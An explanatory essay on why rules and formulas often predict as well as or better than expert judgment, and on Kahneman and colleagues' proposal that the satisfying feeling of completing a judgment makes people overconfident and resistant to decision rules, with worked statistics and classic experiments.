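# Why reaching a judgment makes people confident and reluctant to use decision rules

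## Judgment, decision rules and how accurate each has been

Much professional work involves prediction. A doctor estimates how a disease will progress, a parole board asks whether a prisoner will offend again, and a manager guesses which applicant will do the job well. They can weigh the evidence themselves or apply a fixed rule, such as a formula or a checklist. Researchers have compared the two methods since the 1920s and have usually found that rules do as well as experts or better, yet most professionals still trust their own conclusions. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) proposed that people resist rules because finishing a judgment gives them a satisfaction that they mistake for a sign they are right, and that a rule would take away. How much this reluctance matters depends on how much accuracy people lose when they refuse a rule.

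Suppose a firm has one sales job and two applicants, Ines and Tom. Each file holds a test score, an interviewer's rating and a rating of past experience. The hiring manager reads both files and concludes that Ines will sell more. That is a judgment, a conclusion a person reaches by combining evidence informally, on a matter where competent people may differ somewhat. Another manager might pick Tom from the same files, and so might the same manager on another day. A decision rule is a fixed procedure that gives the same output for the same inputs. For example, the firm could put the three scores on a common scale, add them, and hire the applicant with the higher total. Decision rules range from checklists and weighted sums to machine-learning models, and a rule run by a computer is an algorithm. If the total favours Tom and the manager hires Ines anyway, that is an override, a professional's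 decision to depart from what the rule recommends.

The rule in this example uses the interviewer's rating, which is itself a judgment. The two methods differ in how they combine evidence, whatever kind of evidence it is. The psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996) stress this in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* because critics often think the dispute is between test scores and human impressions. A formula can include a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn, and a case conference can consider test scores. Professionals also can't avoid choosing between the methods by promising to use both. If a formula predicts that an applicant to dental school will do well, and the admissions committee predicts from the same file that she will do badly, the school still has to admit her or turn her down.

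### Meehl's book and the studies that followed

The oldest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess used the records of 3,000 Illinois parolees to count how many of 21 factors favored each man's success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for every man.

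Paul Meehl turned scattered results of this kind into a general question in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In this literature, "clinical" means judgment, whoever does the judging, and "statistical", "actuarial" or "mechanical" means a decision rule. Meehl found about 20 studies that had compared the two. After a correction to one study that he had first scored in the clinicians' favour, the statistical method equalled or beat judgment in every case. In one of the studies, from 1943, college counsellors predicted new students' grades using each student's aptitude score, school record, further tests, an eight-page form and an interview. An equation using only the aptitude score and school record did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

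Hogarth (2006) recounts in *On ignoring scientific evidence* that clinicians were outraged, and many found it degrading that a formula might replace a trained professional. The most persistent critic, the psychologist Robert Holt, argued that the comparisons were unfair because researchers had tried out the formulas on fresh cases beforehand but had given the clinicians no such trial. He also argued that the comparisons left out the parts of clinical work where a human is indispensable. His first objection may partly explain why the formulas won, but it is a weaker defence for clinicians who make predictions every week without checking how they turn out, because they work under the same handicap.

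In the largest test, decades later, Grove and four colleagues searched for every study in English since the 1920s that had compared judgment with a mechanical procedure in predicting health or human behaviour. They kept a study only if both methods had the same information, or if one method's information was part of the other's. In most of the studies the clinicians had more information than the formula, and in none did the formula have more. That left 136 studies, containing 617 comparisons, on subjects from diagnosis to parole violation to bankruptcy. Grove and Meehl report that 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 came out about even, and 8 favoured the clinician. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full analysis published in 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues put the average advantage of the mechanical methods at about 10%.

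The 8 studies that favored clinicians have no subject or type of clinician in common, and Grove and Meehl attribute these results to chance and to the extra information the clinicians had. Clinicians' experience and years of training made little or no difference to how well they did against the formula. Grove and Meehl would award the 64 ties to the formula because it is usually cheaper. That is a fair point about cost, but on accuracy alone, professionals who relied on judgment were at no clear disadvantage in about half the studies.

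The tally also has limits. The philosophers Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, state the general finding as a "Golden Rule" that applies to problems of social prediction in which the expert and the rule use the same evidence. Hogarth adds that nobody can build an adequate model for some problems, so judgment is better by default there. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in a web notebook, *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), wonders whether such experiments reproduce the natural conditions of clinical work, since other research has found that people judge well when problems are presented in everyday form. He leaves the question open.

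### How large the gap is

Many of these studies report accuracy as a correlation between predictions and outcomes, a number that is 0 when the predictions are worthless and 1 when outcomes rise in perfect step with them. Few people have a feel for what a correlation of .3 is worth. Kahneman and colleagues translate it into the percent concordant: the chance that, of two cases picked at random, the one with the higher prediction also turns out higher. If predictions and outcomes both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution (strictly, if they do so jointly), then for a correlation *r*

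percent concordant = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of 0 gives 50%, a coin toss, and a correlation of 1 gives 100%.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 other students from ten measures of ability, background and personality. Their predictions correlated .33 with the real grades on average, while a plain sum of the ten measures correlated .60. Since arcsin(.33) is about .336, the judges' percent concordant is .5 + .336/3.142, or 61%. The typical judge would therefore put 61 of 100 pairs like Ines and Tom in the right order, compared with 70 for the sum and 50 for a coin. The sum's advantage is worth having but modest, and it would still get 30 of the 100 pairs wrong.

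The same arithmetic shows that some of the differences counted as wins in the review of 136 studies were small. Grove's team counted a study for one side when the difference was at least as large as that between correlations of .50 and .57. Those correlations correspond to 67% and 69% concordant pairs, so a formula could be counted as superior for ordering two or three more pairs in a hundred correctly. Many margins were wider.

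Low correlations like these can put people off using a formula. Dawes quotes a dean who had learned that a formula's predictions of how faculty would rate graduate students correlated .4 with the actual ratings, while the admissions committee's predictions correlated .2. "Twice nothing is nothing," the dean wrote. Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%, and that the dean was assuming someone could predict the other 84%. Perhaps nobody can, since the students are about 20 and much of their careers will depend on luck. The algorithms now available are far stronger than any formula in these studies.

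### Why crude rules do well

It is harder to explain why a plain sum beats a committee's judgment than why a formula with carefully calculated weights does. Part of the reason is that a rule always gives the same answer for the same case. Jason Collins, who blogs about decision-making, uses a bathroom scale to explain the difference between bias and noise. A scale that always reads four kilograms too heavy is biased, while one that gives a new reading each time the same person steps on it is noisy. Noise in judgment is unwanted variation in judgments of the same case, and even one person's judgments can vary a good deal. Pathologists' ratings of the severity of biopsy results correlated only .63 with their own ratings on another occasion.

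Bias and noise add up in a simple way. Suppose many managers estimate Tom's future sales, and the true figure later comes out. Their bias is their average error. Each manager's own error is the bias plus that manager's distance from the group's average estimate. Square all the errors and take the mean, and the cross-terms cancel, because the distances from an average sum to zero. This leaves

mean squared error = bias² + noise²,

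where noise is the standard deviation of the estimates. If the managers overestimate by 3 on average and scatter with a standard deviation of 4, the result is 9 + 16 = 25. A rule that always overestimates by 4 is more biased than the managers, yet its squared error is only 16. It has no noise to add.

Dawes reports a way to show how inconsistency makes judges less accurate. A researcher finds the weights that best reproduce one judge's predictions, then uses those weights to predict in the judge's place. The resulting model uses only the information the judge had, but it applies the judge's policy the same way every time. At Illinois, the model of every judge predicted grades better than the judge did. Among 29 clinical psychologists who tried to tell neurotic from psychotic patients, 26 were less accurate than their models. In one study of bank loan officers predicting bankruptcies, the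 officers did better than their models, with 74% correct to 72%, but a reanalysis that rescaled the financial ratios reversed the result for most of the officers.

Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan then asked how much the judge's own weights contributed. They replaced those weights with random ones, drawing 10,000 sets for each study and fixing only the direction, so that a higher test score always counted in a student's favour. They also tried equal weights. The table gives the correlations with the real outcome in four of their studies. The last column is for weights calculated from some of the cases and tested on others.

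| Prediction | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Calculated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades, judges at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Grades, judges at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, or better, and equal weights beat both in every case. So the judges' sense of how much each item mattered added little. Their useful contribution was knowing which items to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, and the random models were built on that knowledge.

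Weights matter little because different weightings of the same evidence mostly agree. If *X* and *Y* are two unrelated scores, the totals *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still correlate .80. Calculated weights also adapt to accidents of the sample, and Dawes estimates that a researcher may need 15 or 20 cases for every item of evidence before they reliably beat equal weights. Equal weights predicted better in the grades studies, which had 90 students and ten items, but calculated weights were clearly better in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 scores. Across the 136 studies, Grove and Meehl likewise found that weighted formulas did best and that unweighted sums of raw scores did not work as well. The case for crude rules is therefore strongest where data are scarce.

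In a study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. They rated specific features of each slide and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the ratings of separate features did predict survival once a statistical model combined them. Although the model depended on the doctors' ratings, the doctors took the study as an unfair condemnation of their abilities, according to Hogarth.

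### The broken leg

A rule can use only the evidence its makers put into it, and Meehl saw early that an expert may therefore know something important that the rule omits. He imagined an equation that gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. If the researcher then learns that the professor broke a thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast, nobody should follow the equation. "Broken leg" is now the standard name for a rare, decisive fact that a rule leaves out, and such a fact is the legitimate reason to override the rule.

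Grove and Meehl set a strict standard for which facts justify overriding a decision rule. A broken leg meets it because anyone can see the cast and everyone agrees that it would disrupt an evening out. If the sales job involves driving, the manager's discovery that Tom has just lost his licence comes close to meeting the standard. An impression that Tom lacked ambition does not, because the manager may have misread him and seeming ambitious is only loosely linked to selling well.

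They also argue that most overrides of a formula fail. Suppose a clinician and a formula each make yes-or-no predictions for the same hundred cases and agree on 80. They are equally accurate on those 80, so any difference in overall accuracy must come from the other 20. If clinicians were usually right when they disagreed with the formula, they would be more accurate overall, but in the studies they hardly ever are.

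Grove and Meehl themselves point out a gap in the argument. Many of the 20 disagreements may involve no special fact, only a clinician weighing the usual evidence a little differently from one day to the next. The disagreements could also include good broken-leg overrides, too few to show in the total, and banning such overrides would then make clinicians less accurate than they already are. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested this. If a study confirmed it, they would advise clinicians to accept that the formula generally does better and to set a high threshold for departing from it.

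## A fictional job candidate and the signal that a judgment is complete

Following Grove and Meehl's advice about overrides would often mean setting aside a conclusion that feels right. Kahneman and colleagues have a theory about that feeling, and they first give readers a chance to notice it in themselves. In the fourth chapter of *Noise*, they describe Michael Gambardi, a fictional candidate for chief executive at a regional financial firm, and ask readers to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 100, the chance that he would still hold the job after two years.

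His file is full of contradictions. He went to Harvard Business School and founded two start-ups that failed. He rose quickly at a large insurance company, where he sped up claims settlement. Colleagues there considered him effective, honest and domineering, and many executives left while he was in charge. He has since steadied a financial company in danger of collapse. Personnel specialists who once interviewed him praised his energy and creativity but also found him arrogant and sometimes tyrannical.

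When Kahneman and his co-authors gave the case to 115 MBA students, the estimates ran from 10 to 95. In Contagious' *Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony on the blind spots of judgement*, Sibony describes a similar exercise with personnel executives, whose answers covered the whole scale from 0 to 100. The people at each end could not believe that anyone had chosen the other end.

Kahneman and colleagues divide what a reader does with the file into three steps. The reader first selects cues, mostly without being aware of it. The file holds more than most people can keep in mind, so one reader remembers the failed start-ups and another the rescued company. The reader then combines these cues informally, without fixed weights. Two readers may therefore form quite different impressions of Gambardi, whereas two managers adding up the scores for Ines and Tom would have to agree. Last, the reader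 matches a number to the impression. Perhaps 60 comes to mind but seems generous, so the reader tries 55, which seems about right. Few people could explain why they chose 55 rather than 52. Readers can differ at every step, so one may give a score of 10 and another 95 after reading the same page.

The reader stops at 55 because the number seems to fit the evidence. Nothing in the file marks an answer as correct, and no result will ever come in, because Gambardi doesn't exist. The reader stops on the signal of judgment completion, a satisfying sense that the evidence and conclusion fit and the judgment is done. This sense arises inside the judge, and Kahneman and his co-authors describe it as "unrelated to any outside information". An answer of 0 or 100 would not produce it, since so much certainty clashes with such mixed evidence. Almost any number in between might, depending on what the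 reader happened to notice.

They compare the feeling to the moment when the pieces of a jigsaw come together. Someone doing a jigsaw can trust that feeling because the manufacturer cut the pieces to make one picture. The facts in Gambardi's file were not made to fit together, and a reader can make them seem to fit by quietly leaving some out.

The exercise is good evidence that judgments vary, but weaker evidence about the feeling that a judgment is complete, because it relies on readers recognising that feeling when someone describes it to them. *Signal failure*, a critical review in Prospect from June 2021, also asks why variation in judgment should count as noise at all, and what the true signal behind it would be. That is a fair question about a fictional candidate, who has no future that could show a judgment to be right, but it has less force for real candidates, who keep or lose their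 jobs.

### From a pleasant feeling to the refusal of a rule

The feeling matters because people misinterpret it. In the eleventh chapter, Kahneman and colleagues report that many company executives told them they trust intuition over analysis. Drawing on a review of research on managers, they define intuition as a judgment about what to do that carries a "conviction of rightness" even though the person cannot spell out the reasons for it. *Exploring intuition and its role in managerial decision making* (Dane and Pratt, 2007) likewise defines intuitions as "affectively charged judgments", meaning judgments that come with emotion attached. Kahneman and colleagues identify the conviction of rightness with the signal that ended the Gambardi exercise.

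1. The signal is a reward that people give themselves. Finishing a judgment feels good, and nobody else has to confirm the answer for the feeling to arrive.
2. People take the feeling for a belief. "The evidence feels right" turns into "I know, even if I don't know why", so a person who is enjoying a sense of fit experiences it as confidence in a prediction.
3. This confidence hides how much about the future nobody knows. People therefore expect far more accuracy than any method could deliver.
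4. A rule that replaces the judgment takes the reward away. If the rule is only modestly more accurate, the improvement does not make up for the loss, and people refuse it.

The third step depends on what the authors call objective ignorance, meaning what cannot be known, or is not known, when someone makes a prediction. It limits the accuracy of any method. Nobody can know today whether a rival will buy Gambardi's new firm next year. What his former deputies say about him in private is knowable, but it isn't in the file. Neither better judgment nor a formula working from the same file can make up for these gaps. The authors hold that objective ignorance causes more error in predictions than bias and noise do.

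Their evidence that the limit is low comes from several fields. In the blog post *Chapter review* (2021), a reader connects the book with the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about 20 years collecting thousands of predictions, many of them about politics, from hundreds of experts. Tetlock concluded that the average expert was "roughly as accurate as a dart-throwing chimpanzee". Kahneman and colleagues add a 2020 study led by the sociologists Sara McLanahan and Matthew Salganik. It used detailed records of families, including whether a child had gone hungry or the household had lost its telephone service. Researchers learned a good deal about deprivation from the records, but could not use them to predict well how any one child's life would turn out.

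Executives seem to expect something quite different. In an informal poll, the authors asked executives how often they would rank two candidates in the right order, and the usual answers fell between 75 and 85% of the time. The formula for the percent concordant, run backwards, gives the correlation that such accuracy would require:

*r* = sin(π × (percent concordant − 1/2)).

Ranking 75% of pairs correctly corresponds to a correlation of .71, and 85% corresponds to .89. In the four studies that Dawes compared, no judge or formula got above .60, which corresponds to 70%. The poll was informal, and executives thinking back over candidates they have ranked may remember pairs who differed plainly, who are easier to rank than two people picked at random. Even so, the executives' estimates are far above the results in those studies.

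Kahneman and his co-authors think that executives who give such answers are both overrating themselves and treating unpredictable events as predictable, an attitude they call the denial of ignorance. It is most tempting, they add, when ignorance is vast, and leaders do report relying on intuition most when a situation is very uncertain. Experience doesn't correct the attitude because people can find a cause for almost anything in hindsight. If Gambardi is out within two years, everyone will remember that he was domineering, and if he lasts, they will remember his energy. Either way, they will forget how unsure they were beforehand.

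### The price of a better method

In the fourth step, Kahneman and colleagues try to explain why executives resist a rule that is more accurate than interviewers. Research on hiring finds that interviewers' judgments rank 59% of pairs of candidates correctly, while mechanical combination of the evidence ranks 65% correctly. Many executives who hear these figures ask why they should bother with a method that still gets a third of the pairs wrong. Yet nobody would buy a lottery ticket with a 59% chance of winning if one with a 65% chance cost the same. Kahneman and colleagues' explanation is that making a judgment is rewarding in itself, and executives who adopt the rule have to give up that reward.

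Suppose a correct ranking is worth *V* to the executive and the feeling of a completed judgment is worth *s*. Judging yields .59*V* + *s* on average and the rule yields .65*V*, so the executive does better by refusing the rule whenever *s* is greater than .06*V*. A fairly small pleasure is enough when little depends on the choice, but it would have to be proportionally larger when a great deal does, as in the choice of a chief executive. The argument therefore implies that resistance to the rule should weaken as the stakes rise, unless the satisfaction of judging rises with them.

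The poll complicates this explanation, because an executive who expects to be right 80% of the time compares .80*V* with .65*V* and will turn down the rule even if *s* is zero. Overconfidence, meaning confidence higher than a person's actual rate of being right, would then explain the refusal without a lost reward. The authors reply that many leaders admit their gut decisions are imperfect and still reject the alternative for being imperfect too. But an executive can admit to being imperfect and still expect to be right 80% of the time. The lost reward is needed only to explain why people who accept that they are right 59% of the time still refuse the rule.

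If executives refuse to use decision rules because they overrate their own judgment, looking at their hiring record should change their minds. But if they refuse because they enjoy reaching a judgment, they could accept everything the record shows and still refuse.

### How well the evidence supports it

The proposal is based on a demonstration, some polls and a definition. Kahneman and colleagues report no experiment that varied the strength of the signal and then measured whether people accepted a rule. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Kahneman said of the whole book that "it's still green, not ripe". He was 87 and did not think he had the 15 years he would normally have given the subject.

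A direct test would have to change only the feeling that a judgment is complete. Researchers could give two groups files that predict success equally well, with details that agree in one group's files and conflict in the other's, and then offer both groups the same formula. Or they could let half the participants finish their estimates and interrupt the others just before the end. If the signal works as proposed, the participants whose files agree and those who finished should be more reluctant to switch to the formula. The experiment would also have to record how satisfied people felt, since details that agree could make them reluctant simply by making them think they were right.

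Some evidence suggests that intuition is sometimes worth trusting. *When should I trust my gut?*, by Dane, Rockmann and Pratt, describes two laboratory studies that compared people who knew a lot about a subject with people who knew little. One study was on basketball and the other on telling genuine designer handbags from fakes. Boston College, where Pratt works, summarises the result as showing that people with deep knowledge of a field can rely on intuition for a broad evaluation that doesn't break down into smaller decisions. A handbag expert's sense that something fits may therefore be informative. Choosing a chief executive does break down into smaller decisions, so the finding isn't evidence that anyone's estimate of Gambardi is accurate.

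Kahneman described a case in which the feeling is a good guide. He told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that people choosing a poster may be happier if they just pick one than if they analyse why they like it. They are trying to predict their own pleasure, so a pleasant feeling is relevant evidence.

In the same conversation, Kahneman explained confidence in a way that supports the first two steps. He said the gut makes "coherent stories in an incoherent world" by stripping out contradictions, and that the simple story makes people confident. He added that other people trust them because they are so confident. This suggests a motive for refusing a formula that is separate from private satisfaction. An executive who announces that a formula chose the new sales director may lose standing with the board, and could refuse the formula for that reason alone.

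The book describes the loss as a feeling of fit, but Sibony and Kahneman have also described it in other ways. Sibony told Contagious that people won't give up "their sense of agency" for modest gains, and Kahneman told Nesterak that people who cannot feel they are doing an intellectual job will resist, and even sabotage, whatever replaces it. Someone could lose control over a decision without having felt the satisfaction of completing a judgment, and could keep formal control while doing no thinking. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) studies a trade much like the one in the price argument, but there people give up control over the decision in exchange for a better outcome.

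### Older explanations

People had explained the resistance long before *Noise*. In 1996, Grove and Meehl answered seventeen objections to decision rules, several of which have nothing to do with feelings. Some clinicians said that no formula existed for their work, that one from another clinic might not suit their patients, or that formulas go out of date as the world changes. Grove and Meehl replied that a clerk could check a borrowed formula by counting its hits and misses, and that change is a problem for clinicians too, because they rely on what they learned years ago. They also took cost seriously. Meehl had once calculated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But a commercial computer report on one personality test cost about $30, and most clinicians they had watched could interpret the same test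 in 10 to 40 minutes. At $30 an hour, a clinician who did it equally well was cheaper.

Other objections sound much more like the signal that a judgment is complete. Some clinicians said their aim was to understand the patient, not to predict. Grove and Meehl called that argument immoral because the patient or the taxpayer is paying for good decisions, and added that it takes evidence to show whether "intellectually satisfying comprehension" improves those decisions. Others said that a formula would spoil a personal bond. Grove and Meehl replied that a clinician who picks the less accurate method for a "pleasant, warm, cozy feeling" is using the patient for the clinician's own emotional ends. Twenty-five years before *Noise*, they had noticed that judging can be enjoyable and that clients may be worse off as a result.

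Grove and Meehl gave their sharpest answer to the objection that the studies "do not apply to me". They imagined 20 studies with about five clinicians in each, where only one or two of the hundred beat the formula. A clinician who has kept no record of past predictions has no grounds for claiming to be one of these exceptions, and Grove and Meehl attributed the claim to "professional narcissism". It could equally come from the signal that a judgment is complete, since all hundred clinicians would have felt the sense of fit, including the 98 or 99 who did no better than the formula.

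Grove and Meehl then offered six causes of the resistance. Professionals fear for their jobs, and their self-respect depends on skills that a formula might match. They are attached to their theories, they think statistics dehumanise patients, and many people dislike the thought of a machine beating a human mind. Grove and Meehl thought the sixth cause, poor education, was probably the biggest. Most training programmes did little to teach sceptical thinking, and many clinicians didn't know that anyone had compared the two methods.

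Some people resist decision rules even when they know the research. The dean whom Dawes quoted knew the figures and still dismissed the formula's advantage, and Kahneman and colleagues report the same response from executives. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that ignorance of the research isn't the only reason for the resistance. Fear of unemployment can't be the only reason either if people with no job at stake also refuse rules, as laboratory volunteers might. The signal that a judgment is complete, by contrast, should affect anyone who has just made up their mind.

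Some objections deserve respect whatever the motive behind them. Grove and Meehl themselves found a few of the seventeen plausible, including the broken leg and the question of which group of past cases a person belongs to. An insurer estimating Meehl's chance of dying within the year gets one figure from his age, another after adding his damaged heart valve, and a third after adding his daily five-mile walk. Each figure is correct for its group, and someone has to choose among them. Sibony told Contagious that patients want a human doctor and defendants a human judge, so replacing people is often undesirable even where it would improve accuracy. A judge may therefore keep discretion for the defendant's sake rather than for the private pleasure of judging.

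### Five predictions

If the account in *Noise* is right, five predictions should hold, and researchers can check them. *Noise* explicitly states only the last one.

1. Confidence follows the coherence of the evidence more than its accuracy. This comes almost directly from the claim that people mistake a sense of fit for a reason to believe. A tidy file that predicts little should make people surer than a messy one that predicts more. Psychologists have a name for the resulting confidence, the illusion of validity.
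2. People who are more confident use a rule less, and lowering their confidence raises its use. This is an inference from the second and fourth steps. Plain overconfidence would produce the same pattern, so it cannot show on its own that people are guarding a reward.
3. Resistance is stronger once people have formed their own judgment. This too is an inference. Someone who hasn't yet judged the case has no feeling of completion to give up, though people may also dislike changing their minds in general.
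4. People accept a rule more readily if it leaves them some judgment. Kahneman and colleagues come close to saying this when they predict that decision makers will reject methods that leave no room for intuition. Kahneman's practical advice to Nesterak was to delay intuition until the separate facts are in, and not to ban it. A wish for control leads to the same prediction.
5. Resistance fades as the algorithm nears perfect accuracy.

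The last prediction rests on the idea that a very accurate algorithm gives people at least as much certainty as they lose. If so, improvements in the middle of the accuracy range should do little, and acceptance should jump near the top. The algebra of *V* and *s* suggests instead that each gain in accuracy would win over a few more people. Sibony seemed to have this more gradual version in mind when he told Contagious that modern AI differs from the simple rules because "the gain is much larger".

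People may also be swayed more by the hope that an algorithm will become perfect than by its record. Berkeley Dietvorst, who studies reactions to algorithms at the University of Chicago's business school, told Chicago Booth that people comparing a machine-learning algorithm with one that never changes may think the learning one is more likely to be near perfect, even if both have performed identically so far. Objective ignorance means that no algorithm will be near perfect at hiring, or at much else. Kahneman told Contagious in 2021 that people think AI is "perfectly valid", but it can't be, because the future is unpredictable. Someone who accepts an algorithm expecting it to be perfect is likely to react badly to its first visible mistake.

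## A clinical case file and confidence that outgrows accuracy

More than fifty years before *Noise*, psychologists were gathering evidence on the first prediction, that confidence follows the coherence of the evidence more than its accuracy. Stuart Oskamp published the best-known early experiment in 1965, and Plous describes it in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. Oskamp divided the case history of "Joseph Kidd", a 29-year-old man with a troubled adolescence, into four parts. The first introduced Kidd as a war veteran who worked as a business assistant in a floral decorating studio. The second covered his childhood to age 12, the third high school and college, and the fourth his army service and later life.

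The judges were 8 clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and 6 undergraduates. After each part, they answered the same 25 questions about Kidd's personality. Each question had five possible answers, and the judges estimated the chance that they had picked the right one, from 20% for a pure guess to 100%.

| Part of the file just read | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
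| 1. Present work | 26% | 33% |
| 2. Childhood | 23% | 39% |
| 3. School and college | 28% | 46% |
| 4. Army and after | 28% | 53% |

Confidence rose by 20 points, while accuracy did not rise significantly and stayed close to the 20% expected from guessing. By the end, more than 90% of the judges were overconfident. Oskamp found no significant differences between the psychologists and the students, so he analysed all 32 judges together. With only 8 psychologists and 6 undergraduates, though, he could easily have missed a modest difference.

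The judges reasonably expected that reading more would help, because it usually does. Their mistake was to become more confident without any sign that it was helping in this case. The experiment also has a weakness: all 25 questions were about one man. A judge who got the wrong idea of Kidd from the first page could have kept it through the whole file, and another patient might have been easier to judge.

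Some critics think that much overconfidence is a statistical artefact. Ratings contain random error, and when people are right only about a quarter of the time on a scale that starts at 20%, most errors can only push the rating up. Harvey (1997) replies that these critics seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something other than what psychologists set out to explain. The critics do have a point about hard questions, since Plous reports that overconfidence is greatest when accuracy is close to chance, and that people who get more than 80% of answers right are often underconfident. Oskamp's final gap of 25 points is therefore probably larger than most professionals would show on easier questions. But the artefact can't explain why the gap grew, since the questions and the scale were the same at every stage.

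People are often willing to bet money on their confidence ratings. In a 1977 experiment that Plous describes, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked 42 people whether they would bet on the answers they had rated at 50 to 1 or better, and 39 agreed. When the researchers offered another group such bets for real, 13 of 19 people accepted. The 13 were wrong on 12% of those answers, compared with the roughly 2% implied by odds of 50 to 1, and all of them would have lost money if the researchers had collected.

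### Forty facts about a horse

Slovic had already found Oskamp's pattern among expert handicappers, who predict the results of horse races from the horses' records. He reported the study in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a 1973 talk. He was studying information overload and chose racing because he thought it resembled investment analysis, where people also have to combine many figures.

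*Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter for intelligence analysts from the Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes Slovic's procedure. Slovic showed eight handicappers a list of 88 facts that appear on a typical record, such as the weight a horse will carry and the number of days since its last race. Each man chose the five facts he would most want, then the 10, the 20 and the 40. Slovic then gave him real figures for 40 past races, with the names removed. For each race, the handicapper ranked the top five horses and stated his confidence four times, once at each level of information.

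*Additional information*, on Jason Collins's blog, gives the percentages. With five facts, the handicappers picked the winner in 17% of races, while a random pick from the ten horses in each race would have been right 10% of the time. They expected to be right 19% of the time, which was close to the truth. They expected 24% with ten facts and more than 30% with 40, but in both cases they were still right 17% of the time.

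These averages cover only eight people, and Slovic warned, in a passage that Big Al (2020) reposts in *Study of Horse Handicappers*, that the flat line was somewhat misleading. With more information, three handicappers became less accurate, three stayed about the same and two improved, while all eight became more confident. Some of the extra confidence was deserved for the two who improved.

Slovic also had the handicappers judge races a second time. They often changed their rankings, and changed them more when they had more facts. The extra facts therefore made them more confident in rankings they were less likely to repeat.

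Later work supports this pattern. Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, report three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy as judges received more information. In one of them, according to The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), the judges were college football experts predicting game results. Tsai and her co-authors suggest that people don't allow for the limits on how much information they can use at once. In a betting experiment in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), sports fans earned less money when they knew the teams' names, but still believed the names improved their predictions.

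All these researchers varied how much evidence people had, but the first prediction is about how well the evidence fits together. The two are easy to confuse because people tend to fit each new fact into the story they already have. But the Center for the Study of Intelligence points out that contradictory information can lower an analyst's confidence, as the theory in *Noise* implies. A proper test of the prediction would hold the amount of evidence fixed and change only its consistency.

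### The illusion of validity

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) proposed that people predict the outcome that best resembles the evidence, and feel confident to the extent that it resembles the evidence better than other outcomes do. For example, people are more confident predicting a B average for a student with two Bs than for one with an A and a C, because two Bs look more like a B student's grades. The illusion of validity is confidence that comes from how consistent the evidence is rather than how well it predicts.

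Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict students' college grades from their scores on pairs of aptitude tests. They said that all the tests had predicted college performance equally well, that the two tests in one pair were highly correlated, and that the two in the other pair were unrelated. The scores were correlated or unrelated as described. The unrelated pair allows better predictions, but people were more confident when they used the correlated pair, whatever grade they predicted. For half the participants, Kahneman and Tversky swapped the names of the tests between the pairs, so the names can't explain the difference.

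The arithmetic shows why the less useful pair feels better. Suppose the firm choosing between Ines and Tom can give its applicants two tests, and that scores on each test correlate .40 with later sales. Put all the scores and the sales figures on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and add each applicant's two scores together. The total's covariance with sales is .40 + .40. If the two tests correlate *c* with each other, the variance of the total is 2 + 2*c*. The correlation between the total and sales is therefore

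.80/√(2 + 2*c*).

If the tests are unrelated, *c* is 0 and the total correlates .57 with sales. If the tests largely measure the same thing, so that *c* is .80, the total correlates only .42 with sales. One test alone would put 63% of pairs of applicants in the right order (the percent concordant). Adding the overlapping test raises this to 64%, and adding the unrelated test raises it to 69%.

The manager doesn't see those percentages, only how often the two scores agree. If scores follow the normal distribution, the chance that an applicant falls on the same side of average on both tests is 1/2 + arcsin(*c*)/π. That is 80% for the overlapping tests and 50% for the unrelated ones. Most applicants therefore look clearly strong or clearly weak on the overlapping tests, while half of those who take the unrelated tests are above average on one and below it on the other, which makes them harder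 to judge. These mixed results occur because the second test gives the manager new information.

Suppose that, on the unrelated tests, Ines scores 1 on both and Tom scores 2 and 0. Because their totals are equal, the usual statistical model predicts the same sales for both, with the same likely error. Yet almost anyone would feel surer about Ines. Kahneman and Tversky describe a compelling intuition that consistent profiles are more predictable, and note that it conflicts with the model.

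Agreement between sources is sometimes a good reason for confidence. Suppose two witnesses, who have not spoken to each other, each identify the right one of two suspects 80% of the time. If they agree, the chance that they are right is .64/(.64 + .04), or 94%. If they disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right. But if the second witness is only repeating what the first one said, the chance that they are right stays at 80%. The mistake is to ignore whether the sources are independent. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, people made this mistake even though they had been told which tests overlapped.

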